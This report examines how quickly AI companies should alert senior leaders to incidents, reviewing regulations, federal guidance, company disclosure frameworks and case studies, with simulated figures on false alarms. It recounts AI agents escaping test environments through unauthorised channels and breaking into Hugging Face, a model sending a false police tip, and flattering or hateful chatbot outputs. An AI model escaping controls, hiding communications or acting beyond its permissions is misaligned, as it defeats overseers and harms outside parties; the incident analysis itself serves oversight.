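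Extending the deadline for reporting a fatal crash from one day to five saves companies from filing a hurried report and correcting it nine days later. It also removes a strong reason to tell senior leaders right away. A company with one day to report needs a quick route from its engineers to the people who sign official documents, but with five days it can do a good deal of investigating first. The company's own rule would have to require earlier notice.

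A chatbot company could adapt the 30-second test for its internal rule by sending a notice whenever someone reports a serious injury and the injured person had discussed a related subject with the assistant in the previous week. Like drug companies' reports, these notices would include many coincidences, because people who are already ill ask chatbots about their illness.

### Federal guidance on training and testing

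No federal law in the United States requires AI developers in general to report incidents. In October 2026, after models from several companies escaped from test environments, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, from technical controls to notifying the government. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the US government's current term.

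The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls or limits. If an outsider tricks an agent into taking those actions, the agencies treat them as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. A chatbot giving dangerous medication advice doesn't fit this definition well, because it is performing its assigned task incorrectly.

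For companies within their scope, the practices come closer to a good internal rule than the statutes do. They cover near misses, defined as events that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under the practices, companies should set criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses in advance, run drills that include reporting, and open a reporting channel for affected outsiders. But the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each company has to devise its own scale, and two companies could score the same escape differently and notify different people.

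Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also recommends that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the relevant risks. This implies some form of executive notice, because an executive can't decide to pause a training run without knowing that something is wrong. Involving executives makes more sense for restarting a project than for pausing one. If an agent is attacking another company's servers at three in the morning, the engineer on duty should stop it before calling an executive. The guidance seems to allow for this, since it separately recommends mechanisms that can block or terminate an agent quickly.

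Guidance on harm to the public may come later. In November 2026, NIST published findings from a workshop with more than 400 participants that covered misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the next tasks, which include updating incident-response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

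### What companies have published

SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI does this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's public summary for the EU code. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is, and whom to tell. Response teams investigate the cause and contain the harm if necessary, and the company determines whether it must report the incident to anyone outside.

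In that order, notice comes after triage but before the full investigation, so OpenAI does not appear to require a full investigation first. But the framework refers only to "notifying appropriate internal teams", with no deadline for telling executives and no criteria for which incidents to tell them about. The internal plan may well contain both. Even PagerDuty's guide for ordinary software faults is clearer about when to contact executives.

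In September 2026, OpenAI made more specific promises about misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of such behaviour. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment staff assign it to one of three tracks. The company aims to publish within 6 business days if a case is ready to disclose, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer.

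The company may also publish a first notice before it has finished investigating, and it favours disclosure when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. This applies the notify-first principle to the public, though the exception for security and legal obligations could be large. It should also speed up notice to executives, since few companies would announce a model's misconduct without telling their leaders first. But 6 business days is a long time by the standards of the medication example. A case flagged at 13:00 on Monday could reach the public on the Tuesday of the following week, six days after engineers had found the cause.

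Senior leaders have a formal role in this process, which is to hear appeals. An employee who thinks an incident should be public can take the matter to them if colleagues disagree. This could help someone like the GM employee who was afraid to press a safety concern, but only if that person is willing to appeal to leaders over colleagues' objections.

The deadlines can't help with behaviour nobody has noticed. OpenAI said it had observed the six cases in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both accounts are right, at least one case went unnoticed for more than four months.

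Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* had already objected to a similar statement because OpenAI is a full signatory to the EU code. Both have a point, since the code sets firm deadlines for reporting serious harm and serious security breaches, but a model that invents missing data during training would not usually count as either. OpenAI's framework covers some behaviour that no law requires it to report.

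Other leading companies' published policies have tended to focus on catastrophic risk. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to a designated officer, who was to update the board regularly on substantial cases. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework dealt mainly with models that reach dangerous levels of capability, and with telling governments if one posed a serious and unmitigated risk to the public. Neither policy was designed for incidents such as a run of complaints about medication. Microsoft's one-hour test is more useful for these, but it measures how fast staff act rather than how soon leaders are told.

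### Should near misses and internal incidents count?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, thinks current laws miss too much. Its September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, starts from an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn.

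Kara recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use. He would also require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, specify which data developers must keep, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and check that companies carry out their repairs. He also proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. He points out that the public learned of recent incidents through outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and voluntary statements by developers; a working reporting system would have caught more of them.

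The Hugging Face case is strong evidence for the first two proposals. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI called it the most severe model-driven activity of its kind to date. If the worst such event a company has seen falls below the legal threshold, that threshold is not much use as an early warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, and AI catastrophes are too.

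Still, there are decent reasons to keep the legal threshold narrow, starting with the volume of incidents. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. A thousand would be about eleven a day. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing because there is so much data to review. A regulator that received even a small share of that data would need similar help from AI. The EU has already delayed its high-risk rules, partly because national authorities were not ready, and those rules are narrower than what Kara proposes.

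Near misses are also hard to define for a system that talks to millions of people. If every dangerous reply in the medication example counted as a near miss, the company would have to send the regulator 1,000 reports a day. Counting the whole fault as one near miss would require only one report, but somebody would have to decide that the replies belonged together. The federal definition mostly avoids this problem because it covers only agents that come close to breaking their operator's controls. A definition that covered ordinary harm would need its own limits, such as a minimum number of similar replies.

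A third worry is that a duty to report near misses could make companies look for fewer of them. Engineers may be slower to write down a near miss if they know the record will become a legal document. Kara's proposal for legal protection is meant to prevent this. Without something like it, the wider duty could easily lead companies to record fewer near misses.

There is a good case for requiring developers to report escapes from testing and other serious near misses, if the law defines these narrowly enough to keep the number of reports manageable. The case for requiring them to report every near miss is much weaker. These conclusions don't settle what a company should tell its own leaders, because an internal threshold is much easier to correct than a legal one. A company that told its leaders only about incidents reportable in California would not have told them about the Hugging Face break-in.

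## What happened in AI incidents when leaders learned early or late?

A company can lose time in an incident when staff are slow to recognise the harm (detection), when they are slow to tell senior leaders (escalation), or when leaders who know are slow to act (decision). A deadline for telling senior leaders shortens only escalation. In seven incidents between 2023 and 2026, detection and decision seem to have taken most of the time. A deadline measured in hours might have made a real difference in one of them, the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in.

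That count may understate the escalation problem, because companies wrote many of the accounts themselves and few would volunteer that their staff had held back bad news for a week. The Cruise crash is the only case in which an outside law firm established the hour at which the chief executive heard.

The table breaks each of the five incidents that involved deployed products into the six moments. Users often noticed the trouble before the company spoke, so "Outsiders hear" refers to the company's first statement to the public or to officials. Clock times are Pacific.

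| Moment | ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Claude's worse answers, 2025 | Cruise crash, 2023 | Tumbler Ridge attacker's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | 24 April | Late on 7 July | 5 August | 2 October, 21:29 | February 2026, with the attack |
| Someone notices | By 27 April | 8 July | Early August (users) | Within 20 minutes | June 2025 |
| Triage ends | 27 April | 8 July | About the start of September | 23:30 | June 2025 |
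| Leaders hear | By 27 April | By 9 July | Unknown | 23:55 for the crash, 06:25 for the dragging | Disputed |
| Outsiders hear | 27 April | 8 July | 9 September | From 00:45 | After the attack |
| Engineers know the cause | Early assessment by 2 May | By 12 July | By 12 September | Preliminary account the next day | Does not apply |

### Fast fixes at OpenAI and xAI

An OpenAI update that made ChatGPT too flattering began reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That Sunday, Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on X that recent updates had made the model too flattering and that fixes were coming, and staff changed the model's instructions that night. OpenAI has not said exactly when he heard about the problem, but he clearly knew before engineers could explain it.

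Detection took two or three days. Once staff had recognised the problem, escalation took less than a day, and leaders did not delay the repair. Restoring the old version took about another 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. If a deadline had run from the first credible complaint, perhaps on the Friday or Saturday, the company might have changed the instructions a day sooner. The update had been live for about three and a half days when the company changed them, so acting a day sooner would have cut users' exposure by a little under a third.

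OpenAI had a better chance to prevent the harm before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not call the problem flattery. Automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the test and trial results, launched the update, and later admitted that launching it was the wrong decision.

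OpenAI did not say who made that decision, so it is unclear whether senior leaders knew about the testers' doubts. A deadline for reporting incidents would not have applied, because the update had not yet reached the public. A rule that covered near misses might have brought the doubts to senior leaders. But a vice president who read that the model felt slightly off but the measurements favoured release would probably have let the launch go ahead. OpenAI's own remedy is more promising. It has committed to blocking a launch over a behaviour problem based on testers' judgement, even when trial results look good.

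xAI's chatbot Grok also misbehaved in public. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X, in replies that anyone could read. xAI acknowledged the posts that day, began deleting them and stopped Grok from replying in text. Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too eager to please its users. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

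xAI's apology leaves open how much of those 16 hours passed before someone told a senior leader. Part of the period fell overnight in California, so a faster message to Musk might have saved a few hours. The company had already promised something more useful. In May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI said it would set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automatic systems missed. A team like that, with the authority to switch off the replies, could have acted before most of the company woke up.

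Both companies had an advantage because users could easily recognise a fawning or hateful reply and post a screenshot of it. Executives could see these screenshots without waiting for a notice.

### Why complaints about Claude settled nothing

The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were much harder to see. The first, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, began on 5 August, and engineers deployed a fix 30 days later, on 4 September. Another began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Engineers reversed the change that caused it eight days later, on 2 September.

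The symptoms probably explain part of that difference, because a Thai word in an English sentence is plainly a malfunction, while a mediocre answer could be due to chance. But the comparison makes the second response look better than it was, because engineers began investigating in late August, soon after the second bug appeared and about three weeks after the first.

The early complaints were uninformative because the bug affected so few requests. Suppose users complain about 1 in 1,000 normal answers and 1 in 100 answers that the bug has made worse. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, as in early August, complaints would rise by about 7 per cent, which a support team could easily put down to chance. With 16 per cent affected, as in the worst hour on 31 August, they would more than double.

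Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change to how engineers spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Anthropic admits that staff knew about the complaints but didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its response. According to its later account, the investigation began in late August. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, staff opened an incident in the week before 9 September. Both can be true if engineers looked into the complaints for several days before declaring an incident. If a deadline for telling leaders had run from the declaration, those days would not have counted toward it.

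Engineers could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change on that model as a precaution. Anthropic published its first public notice on 9 September, after engineers had deployed fixes for the two problems the notice described. Three days later, the company added an older model to the list of affected models and announced that it had identified the causes.

Neither account includes the date Anthropic's senior leaders heard. Even if they heard late, escalation can't have taken much of the first three weeks, because staff had not yet recognised that anything unusual was happening. A four-hour deadline for telling leaders would not yet have started.

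If someone had asked them, leaders could have helped by relaxing the privacy rules that slowed the engineers' search. That decision belongs to someone senior because it affects users who never complained. Otherwise, the remedies Anthropic chose mostly concern detection, including tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and continuous testing of the system customers use.

### Cruise: the chief executive knew by midnight

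On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise and General Motors, its majority owner, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators afterwards. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in a filing with a California regulator.

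Cruise's leaders heard about the crash early. An alert went out to staff within 20 minutes. By 23:30 the company had raised the crash to its highest severity level. At 23:55, less than two and a half hours after the crash, Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, joined the online channel where staff were handling the response. At that point the leaders knew that another car had thrown the woman in front of the taxi. As far as the law firm could establish, they did not know that the taxi had dragged her.

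That news took longer. A contractor at the scene had seen a trail of blood and had some idea of what it meant. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of uploading his pictures to the usual channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The taxi's full video was ready at 02:14, but Cruise's software didn't alert staff until 06:28, because it first had to process the rest of the vehicle's data.

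Meanwhile an engineering director, Matt Wood, had worked out from other data that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 03:45 in a channel with 77 employees. The chief operating officer, Gil West, passed the news to Vogt and five other senior leaders at 06:25, 2 hours and 40 minutes later. Staff could have learned this an hour and a half before Wood's message if they had been alerted when the video was ready.

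By then the leaders had a public position to defend. News reports had blamed the taxi for the whole accident, and senior staff had spent the night trying to correct them. Cruise had issued a statement at 00:53 that did not mention the dragging, because the people who wrote it didn't know the dragging had happened. At 06:45 the leaders discussed whether to amend the statement. According to one employee, they decided that changing it would damage their credibility. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

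At 12:40 engineers asked whether Cruise should take its taxis off the road until a quick fix was ready. Vogt and West thought there was too little evidence to justify this, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Both men knew by then that the taxi had dragged an injured woman, and engineers had shown them a chart of its movements. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit, which stopped the driverless fleet.

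For its meetings with officials on 3 October, Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to describe the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Before the meeting with the federal car-safety regulator, a company lawyer had called the taxi's movement the "biggest issue", and Wood had prepared an answer about it. The officials didn't ask about it, and nobody at Cruise raised it. Cruise sent the regulator the video at 13:40, but left the dragging out of its written report an hour later and its next report on 10 October. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the first report, and a lawyer who did know worked on the draft without adding it.

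More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before these meetings, but some of the people who spoke for Cruise had not. A vice president who briefed the mayor's office said she was unaware of it beforehand. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) describes staff learning about it "on the fly" as they watched the video with officials. First American and Blackbaud had similar failures, in which people inside the company knew something its spokespeople did not. Cruise needed a rule that important updates be shared across teams as well as with senior leaders.

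Cruise's leaders heard an incomplete account at midnight, committed to it in public before 01:00, and then found it hard to retract. If they had first heard at 06:25, they would have had both facts from the start, so early notice arguably did harm here. But reporters were already publishing stories, and somebody at Cruise would have answered them with or without Vogt. A more practical lesson is that a company shouldn't describe the order of events in public until someone has watched the full recording.

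The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, though it did not interview them. Smith (2024) points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors, so outsiders can't tell when the parent company's leaders learned about the dragging. Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives. Requiring staff to tell leaders within hours would not have changed what Vogt knew, because he was informed before midnight, within any reasonable deadline of that kind.

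### Tumbler Ridge: the police never heard

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died of a self-inflicted wound. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. Unlike in the other cases, the main complaint is that OpenAI kept quiet about a dangerous user, though a lawyer for some of the people who were at the school also alleges that ChatGPT helped her plan the attack.

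An automated system had flagged the suspect's account, and human reviewers then examined it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), she had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided her conversations didn't meet that standard, and it contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

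Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of staff debated whether to call the police and decided against it. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the safety team recommended a referral, that company leaders vetoed it, and that the choice lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, according to Claims Journal (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, but that denial leaves open whether another executive took part.

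Outsiders can't easily judge how alarming the conversations were, either. British Columbia, which is also suing, complains that OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

In either account, requiring staff to tell leaders within hours would probably not have changed the result. About eight months passed between the flag and the attack. If leaders vetoed the referral, they already knew about the case. If staff decided by themselves, mandatory notice would have brought the decision to leaders, who would presumably have applied the company's existing standard and reached the same answer.

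The standard itself mattered more. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company had since relaxed it (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers now allow that someone planning violence may not mention a target, a weapon and a time to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. She was writing to angry ministers two weeks after the killings and had a strong incentive to say so, but the change she describes is specific and directly concerns the June decision.

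A different notice rule might still have helped. When trained reviewers disagree about a threat to someone's life, the company could require a named senior person to decide and record the reasons. That person might have been more willing than the group to depart from a strict reading of the criteria. The record would also have answered the question now disputed in the lawsuits.

Closing the account did more to protect OpenAI's service than to protect other people. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect. The company found it only after her name became public. This detection failure was in addition to the earlier decision. Altman apologised to the town in April 2026.

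### Two cases from testing

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed it. A strict reporting deadline could have started only then, so it might have brought the call to the police forward by just a few days. In the same round of disclosures, Anthropic reported that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website in May and August.

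OpenAI had warnings well before its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the company's technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the same channel, and the on-call staff who looked into it let the test continue. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, but it didn't know who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

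Two groups of employees had seen signs of the trouble, so detection was only part of the problem. Sabin doesn't report whether either group told senior leaders. If neither did, a rule requiring same-day notice whenever an agent goes online without permission would have brought both warnings to the same people at least 19 days before Hugging Face's announcement. A second odd event involving the same channel, a month after the first, is harder to dismiss than a single odd event during a test, and a better reason to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

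Leaders might have let the test run anyway. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening for a while and that models under evaluation ran on a system without monitoring by default. If executives had grown used to agents escaping, another report might not have alarmed them. The notice would have needed to ask OpenAI's managers to decide whether to stop the test, because they could then hardly have let it continue by oversight.

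### Where the time went

The next table separates the delays as far as the public record allows. Cruise has two rows because its leaders learned of the crash and the dragging separately.

| Case | Detection | Escalation | Decision | Would an hours-long deadline have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 2 to 3 days | Under a day | Hours, after a launch despite testers' doubts | Slightly |
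| Grok's posts | Part of 16 hours | Part of 16 hours | Part of 16 hours | By a few hours at most |
| Claude's worse answers | About 3 weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not |
| Cruise, the crash | Minutes | About 2.5 hours | Leaders joined the response at once | No |
| Cruise, the dragging | About 6 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes | Leaders kept the taxis running and left the statement alone | No |
| Tumbler Ridge | Unknown for the first account; until after the attack for the second | Disputed | No referral in about 8 months | Probably not |
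| Philadelphia tip | About 2 months | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Hugging Face | First signs about 7 weeks before the attack became public | Unknown, possibly weeks | On-call staff let the test continue | Possibly |

In the incidents where escalation can be timed, it took hours, while detection took anywhere from minutes to months. A company with Anthropic's experience in 2025 would gain more from better monitoring than from a stricter notice rule. At Cruise, leaders knew about the dragging almost three hours before their first meeting with an official, and faster notice could have given them at most a few more hours.

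## What does early notice cost, and can the cost be reduced?

In most of the incidents just described, a deadline for telling leaders would have saved little time. A rule with such modest benefits is worthwhile only if its drawbacks are small, and early notice has several. Many notices are false alarms. Senior people who hear about an incident may get in the engineers' way, or may announce or order something based on information that later proves wrong. Each notice also leaves a dated record that a court may read.

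A company can avoid many of the drawbacks of early notice by deciding carefully who receives it, what it contains and what the recipient may do. Legal exposure is the hardest drawback to reduce.

### False alarms

Suppose a company sees 200 candidate events a month (complaints, alerts and odd test results that might point to an AI incident), and 4 of them are serious. A sensitive trigger that catches 95 per cent of the serious events and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest produces about 23 notices a month, of which 16 per cent concern serious events. A strict trigger that catches 80 per cent of the serious events and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest produces about 7 notices, of which 45 per cent concern serious events.

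Most of the sensitive trigger's notices are false alarms because harmless events outnumber serious ones by 49 to 1. It catches about 7 more serious events a year than the strict trigger but raises 188 more false alarms, or 26 for each additional catch. By the earlier decision rule, the sensitive trigger is the better choice if each notice has a 50% chance of speeding up mitigation of a fault like the medication one, but not if the chance is 10%.

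False alarms can also make leaders pay less attention to real ones. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound so often that staff respond slowly or stop responding. The sensitive trigger catches 3.8 serious events a month on average and the strict trigger catches 3.2, so the sensitive trigger would lose its advantage if the extra false alarms made leaders 16 per cent less likely to act on a notice. An executive who gets one false alarm per working day hears far fewer than a nurse does, but a drop of 16 per cent still seems plausible.

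Drug trials show how bad over-reporting can get. Sponsors must quickly tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about reactions that are serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug. The FDA's office for cancer and blood diseases received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year from 2006 to 2014. Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials checked a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and found only 22 (14 per cent) informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016).

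Mezher (2016) reports in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* that more than half of the sampled reports described reactions that the sponsor's own documents already listed as expected. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, and FDA officials classed 16 of those as anticipated, which left 22. The FDA had tried to reduce uninformative reports in 2010 with a rule that clarified what to report and told sponsors to analyse events together, but the number of reports rose slightly afterwards.

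An uninformative report differs somewhat from a false alarm, because the patient really did fall ill. The officials warned that such reports could make real dangers harder to detect, though their audit couldn't show that this had happened. The FDA's 14 per cent is close to the sensitive trigger's 16 per cent, but the FDA office received about 48 reports a day, while the imaginary company's leaders get 23 a month.

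Needless reports took up less of the regulator's time in Britain when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, received about 500 calls a week on its breach line in the first few months. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to an official that the breach didn't need reporting, according to *CBI Cyber Security*, a speech by the office's deputy commissioner (Dipple-Johnstone, 2018). Some organisations were reporting just to be transparent, and others thought they had to report everything. Dipple-Johnstone expected this in the early months of a new law. Needless reports can take little effort to deal with, since a conversation was often enough.

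PagerDuty has had even less trouble. Anyone at the company can start its process for major incidents, and interns have done so in their first week. PagerDuty's *Incident Response Training Course* (2018) says the company had feared many false alarms but had seen only two, both reasonable given what people knew at the time. The course also says the policy made incidents end dramatically faster, but gives no figures. PagerDuty sells alerting software, so it has an interest in encouraging people to raise alarms. Its outages are also much easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot.

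Incentives probably explain part of the difference between PagerDuty and the drug companies. A sponsor that fails to report a reaction may face a lawsuit, while a needless report mostly takes up FDA staff time. The FDA officials named liability as one of the main barriers to better reports, and Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* records Jarow's complaint that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often. At PagerDuty, people who raise the alarm wake their own colleagues. An AI company that punished missed notices but ignored needless ones would probably receive too many needless reports, as the FDA does.

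### Raise the threshold before extending the deadline

The European Commission's 2025 proposal to loosen the GDPR would reduce the burden of reporting data breaches. Companies would have 96 hours to report instead of 72, and would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to cause a "high risk" to people, rather than any risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. All companies would also use a common template, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

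The higher threshold would probably matter more than the additional day. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference to most companies, because a first report will contain little detail either way.

The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments oppose the Commission's plan for a single EU portal for incident reports and want one entry point in each country.

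An AI company whose leaders complain about too many notices can either extend the deadline for sending them or improve the threshold that triggers them. A longer deadline lets staff weed out more false alarms, but it also delays every notice about a real emergency. A better threshold removes false alarms without delaying the other notices, so the company should try that first.

A short triage can improve the threshold. Suppose the company keeps the sensitive trigger but gives engineers two hours to check each alert before leaders are told. In that time they rule out three-quarters of the false alarms but mistakenly dismiss 5 per cent of the serious events the trigger caught.

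| Method | Serious events caught, out of 4 a month | False alarms a month | Notices a month | Share of notices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive trigger | 3.8 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 16% |
| Strict trigger | 3.2 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 45% |
| Sensitive trigger, then two hours of triage | 3.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 42% |

The combination is nearly as accurate as the strict trigger and misses half as many serious events. But these figures are invented, and AI faults are hard to rule out. If engineers could dismiss only a quarter of the false alarms within two hours, leaders would still get about 18 notices a month.

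More than half of the reports in the FDA's sample concerned reactions that were already expected, which suggests another filter. A company could keep a list of faults its leaders know about and put new cases of these in the next scheduled update, unless the fault had become more common or more harmful.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on how many people are called in. PagerDuty estimates in its course that a conference call with 100 mostly idle people, at $100 an hour each, costs $10,000 an hour. Twenty false alarms a month that each led to an hour-long call of this size would cost $200,000. Twenty messages to one executive who spent 15 minutes on each would take five hours of the executive's time. PagerDuty used to page every engineer for each serious incident, which worked well with 5 engineers and badly with 50.

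### Keeping leaders out of the engineers' way

PagerDuty uses the term "executive swoop" for senior people disrupting a response. An executive may overrule the incident commander, urge everyone to finish within ten minutes, or ask whether the incident deserves its severity level. PagerDuty's *Incident Commander* says the most common form is a request for information, such as a spreadsheet of affected customers. Attempts to override the commander are rare but can cripple the response. The company leaves debates about severity until afterwards because they used to take up the first ten minutes of a call.

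These descriptions come from people who have handled many incidents, and they are good evidence that interference happens. They don't show how often it happens or how much it prolongs incidents.

PagerDuty's solution is to inform executives without giving them command. During an incident the commander outranks everyone, including the chief executive, and can remove people from the call. If an executive starts giving orders, the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" The executive must then either take over the whole job or stop interrupting. This works only if the chief executive has agreed to it beforehand. The instructor of PagerDuty's course, who once worked in the airline industry, doubted that airlines would accept it.

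Executives follow the incident in a separate chat room, where one staff member posts updates and answers questions. Executives are not allowed to speak in the engineers' room. Updates come every 20 to 30 minutes because writing them takes time. If an update takes five minutes to write, a person sending one every five minutes would have no time for anything else, but sending one every half hour would take only a sixth of their time.

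Keeping leaders uninformed can cause interference too. In the badly managed version of Google's story about Mary, a senior manager phones her boss, furious that nobody has told him about the outage. An executive who expects an update at 14:00 seems less likely to call an engineer at 13:40. When an incident is public, leaders will hear about it from customers or reporters anyway, so an investigate-first rule can't keep them out of the response.

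PagerDuty's rules suit outages, where everyone wants the service back. An AI incident also raises questions that an incident commander shouldn't decide alone. PagerDuty tells an executive who wants a list of affected customers that the company can have the list or the fix, but not both. In the medication example, the assistant has given about 167 dangerous replies by 13:00, and the company needs a list to warn the people who received them. Somebody outside the repair team should start compiling it immediately.

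The commander could sensibly decide how to investigate and repair the fault, while a named executive decides whether to warn users and how long a product stays off. The executive should be able to order a stop that the commander thinks unnecessary, but not to lift one until the repair has passed agreed tests, since leaders at Cruise kept the taxis running when engineers asked about taking them off the road. Some stops would be needless under this arrangement, so it matters how much those stops cost.

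### Acting on facts that turn out to be wrong

An early account of an incident can correctly describe what is happening but give the wrong cause. Google describes an outage in its Kubernetes service, which runs customers' software on groups of machines called clusters. At 06:41 one Thursday, an alarm alerted an on-call engineer that attempts to create new clusters were failing. At 07:24 a colleague told customers that cluster creation was failing in a region of Europe, which was correct but incomplete.

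By 09:56 the team suspected a corrupted file on DockerHub, a public software library run by another company. Engineers started rebuilding Google's software to fetch the file from elsewhere. An hour later, with the work 90 per cent done, they found they had missed a setting and had to begin again. At 11:29 an engineer noticed that the file was coming from Google's own stored copy rather than DockerHub. His colleagues deleted the bad copy, and the outage was over by 12:11.

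An executive who had asked for the cause at 10:00 and passed it on to customers would have blamed another company, Docker, for a fault in Google's own storage. Google's account doesn't mention anyone doing this in public. The 07:24 message avoided the risk by describing only what customers could see. First notices, and any public statements leaders base on them, should do the same.

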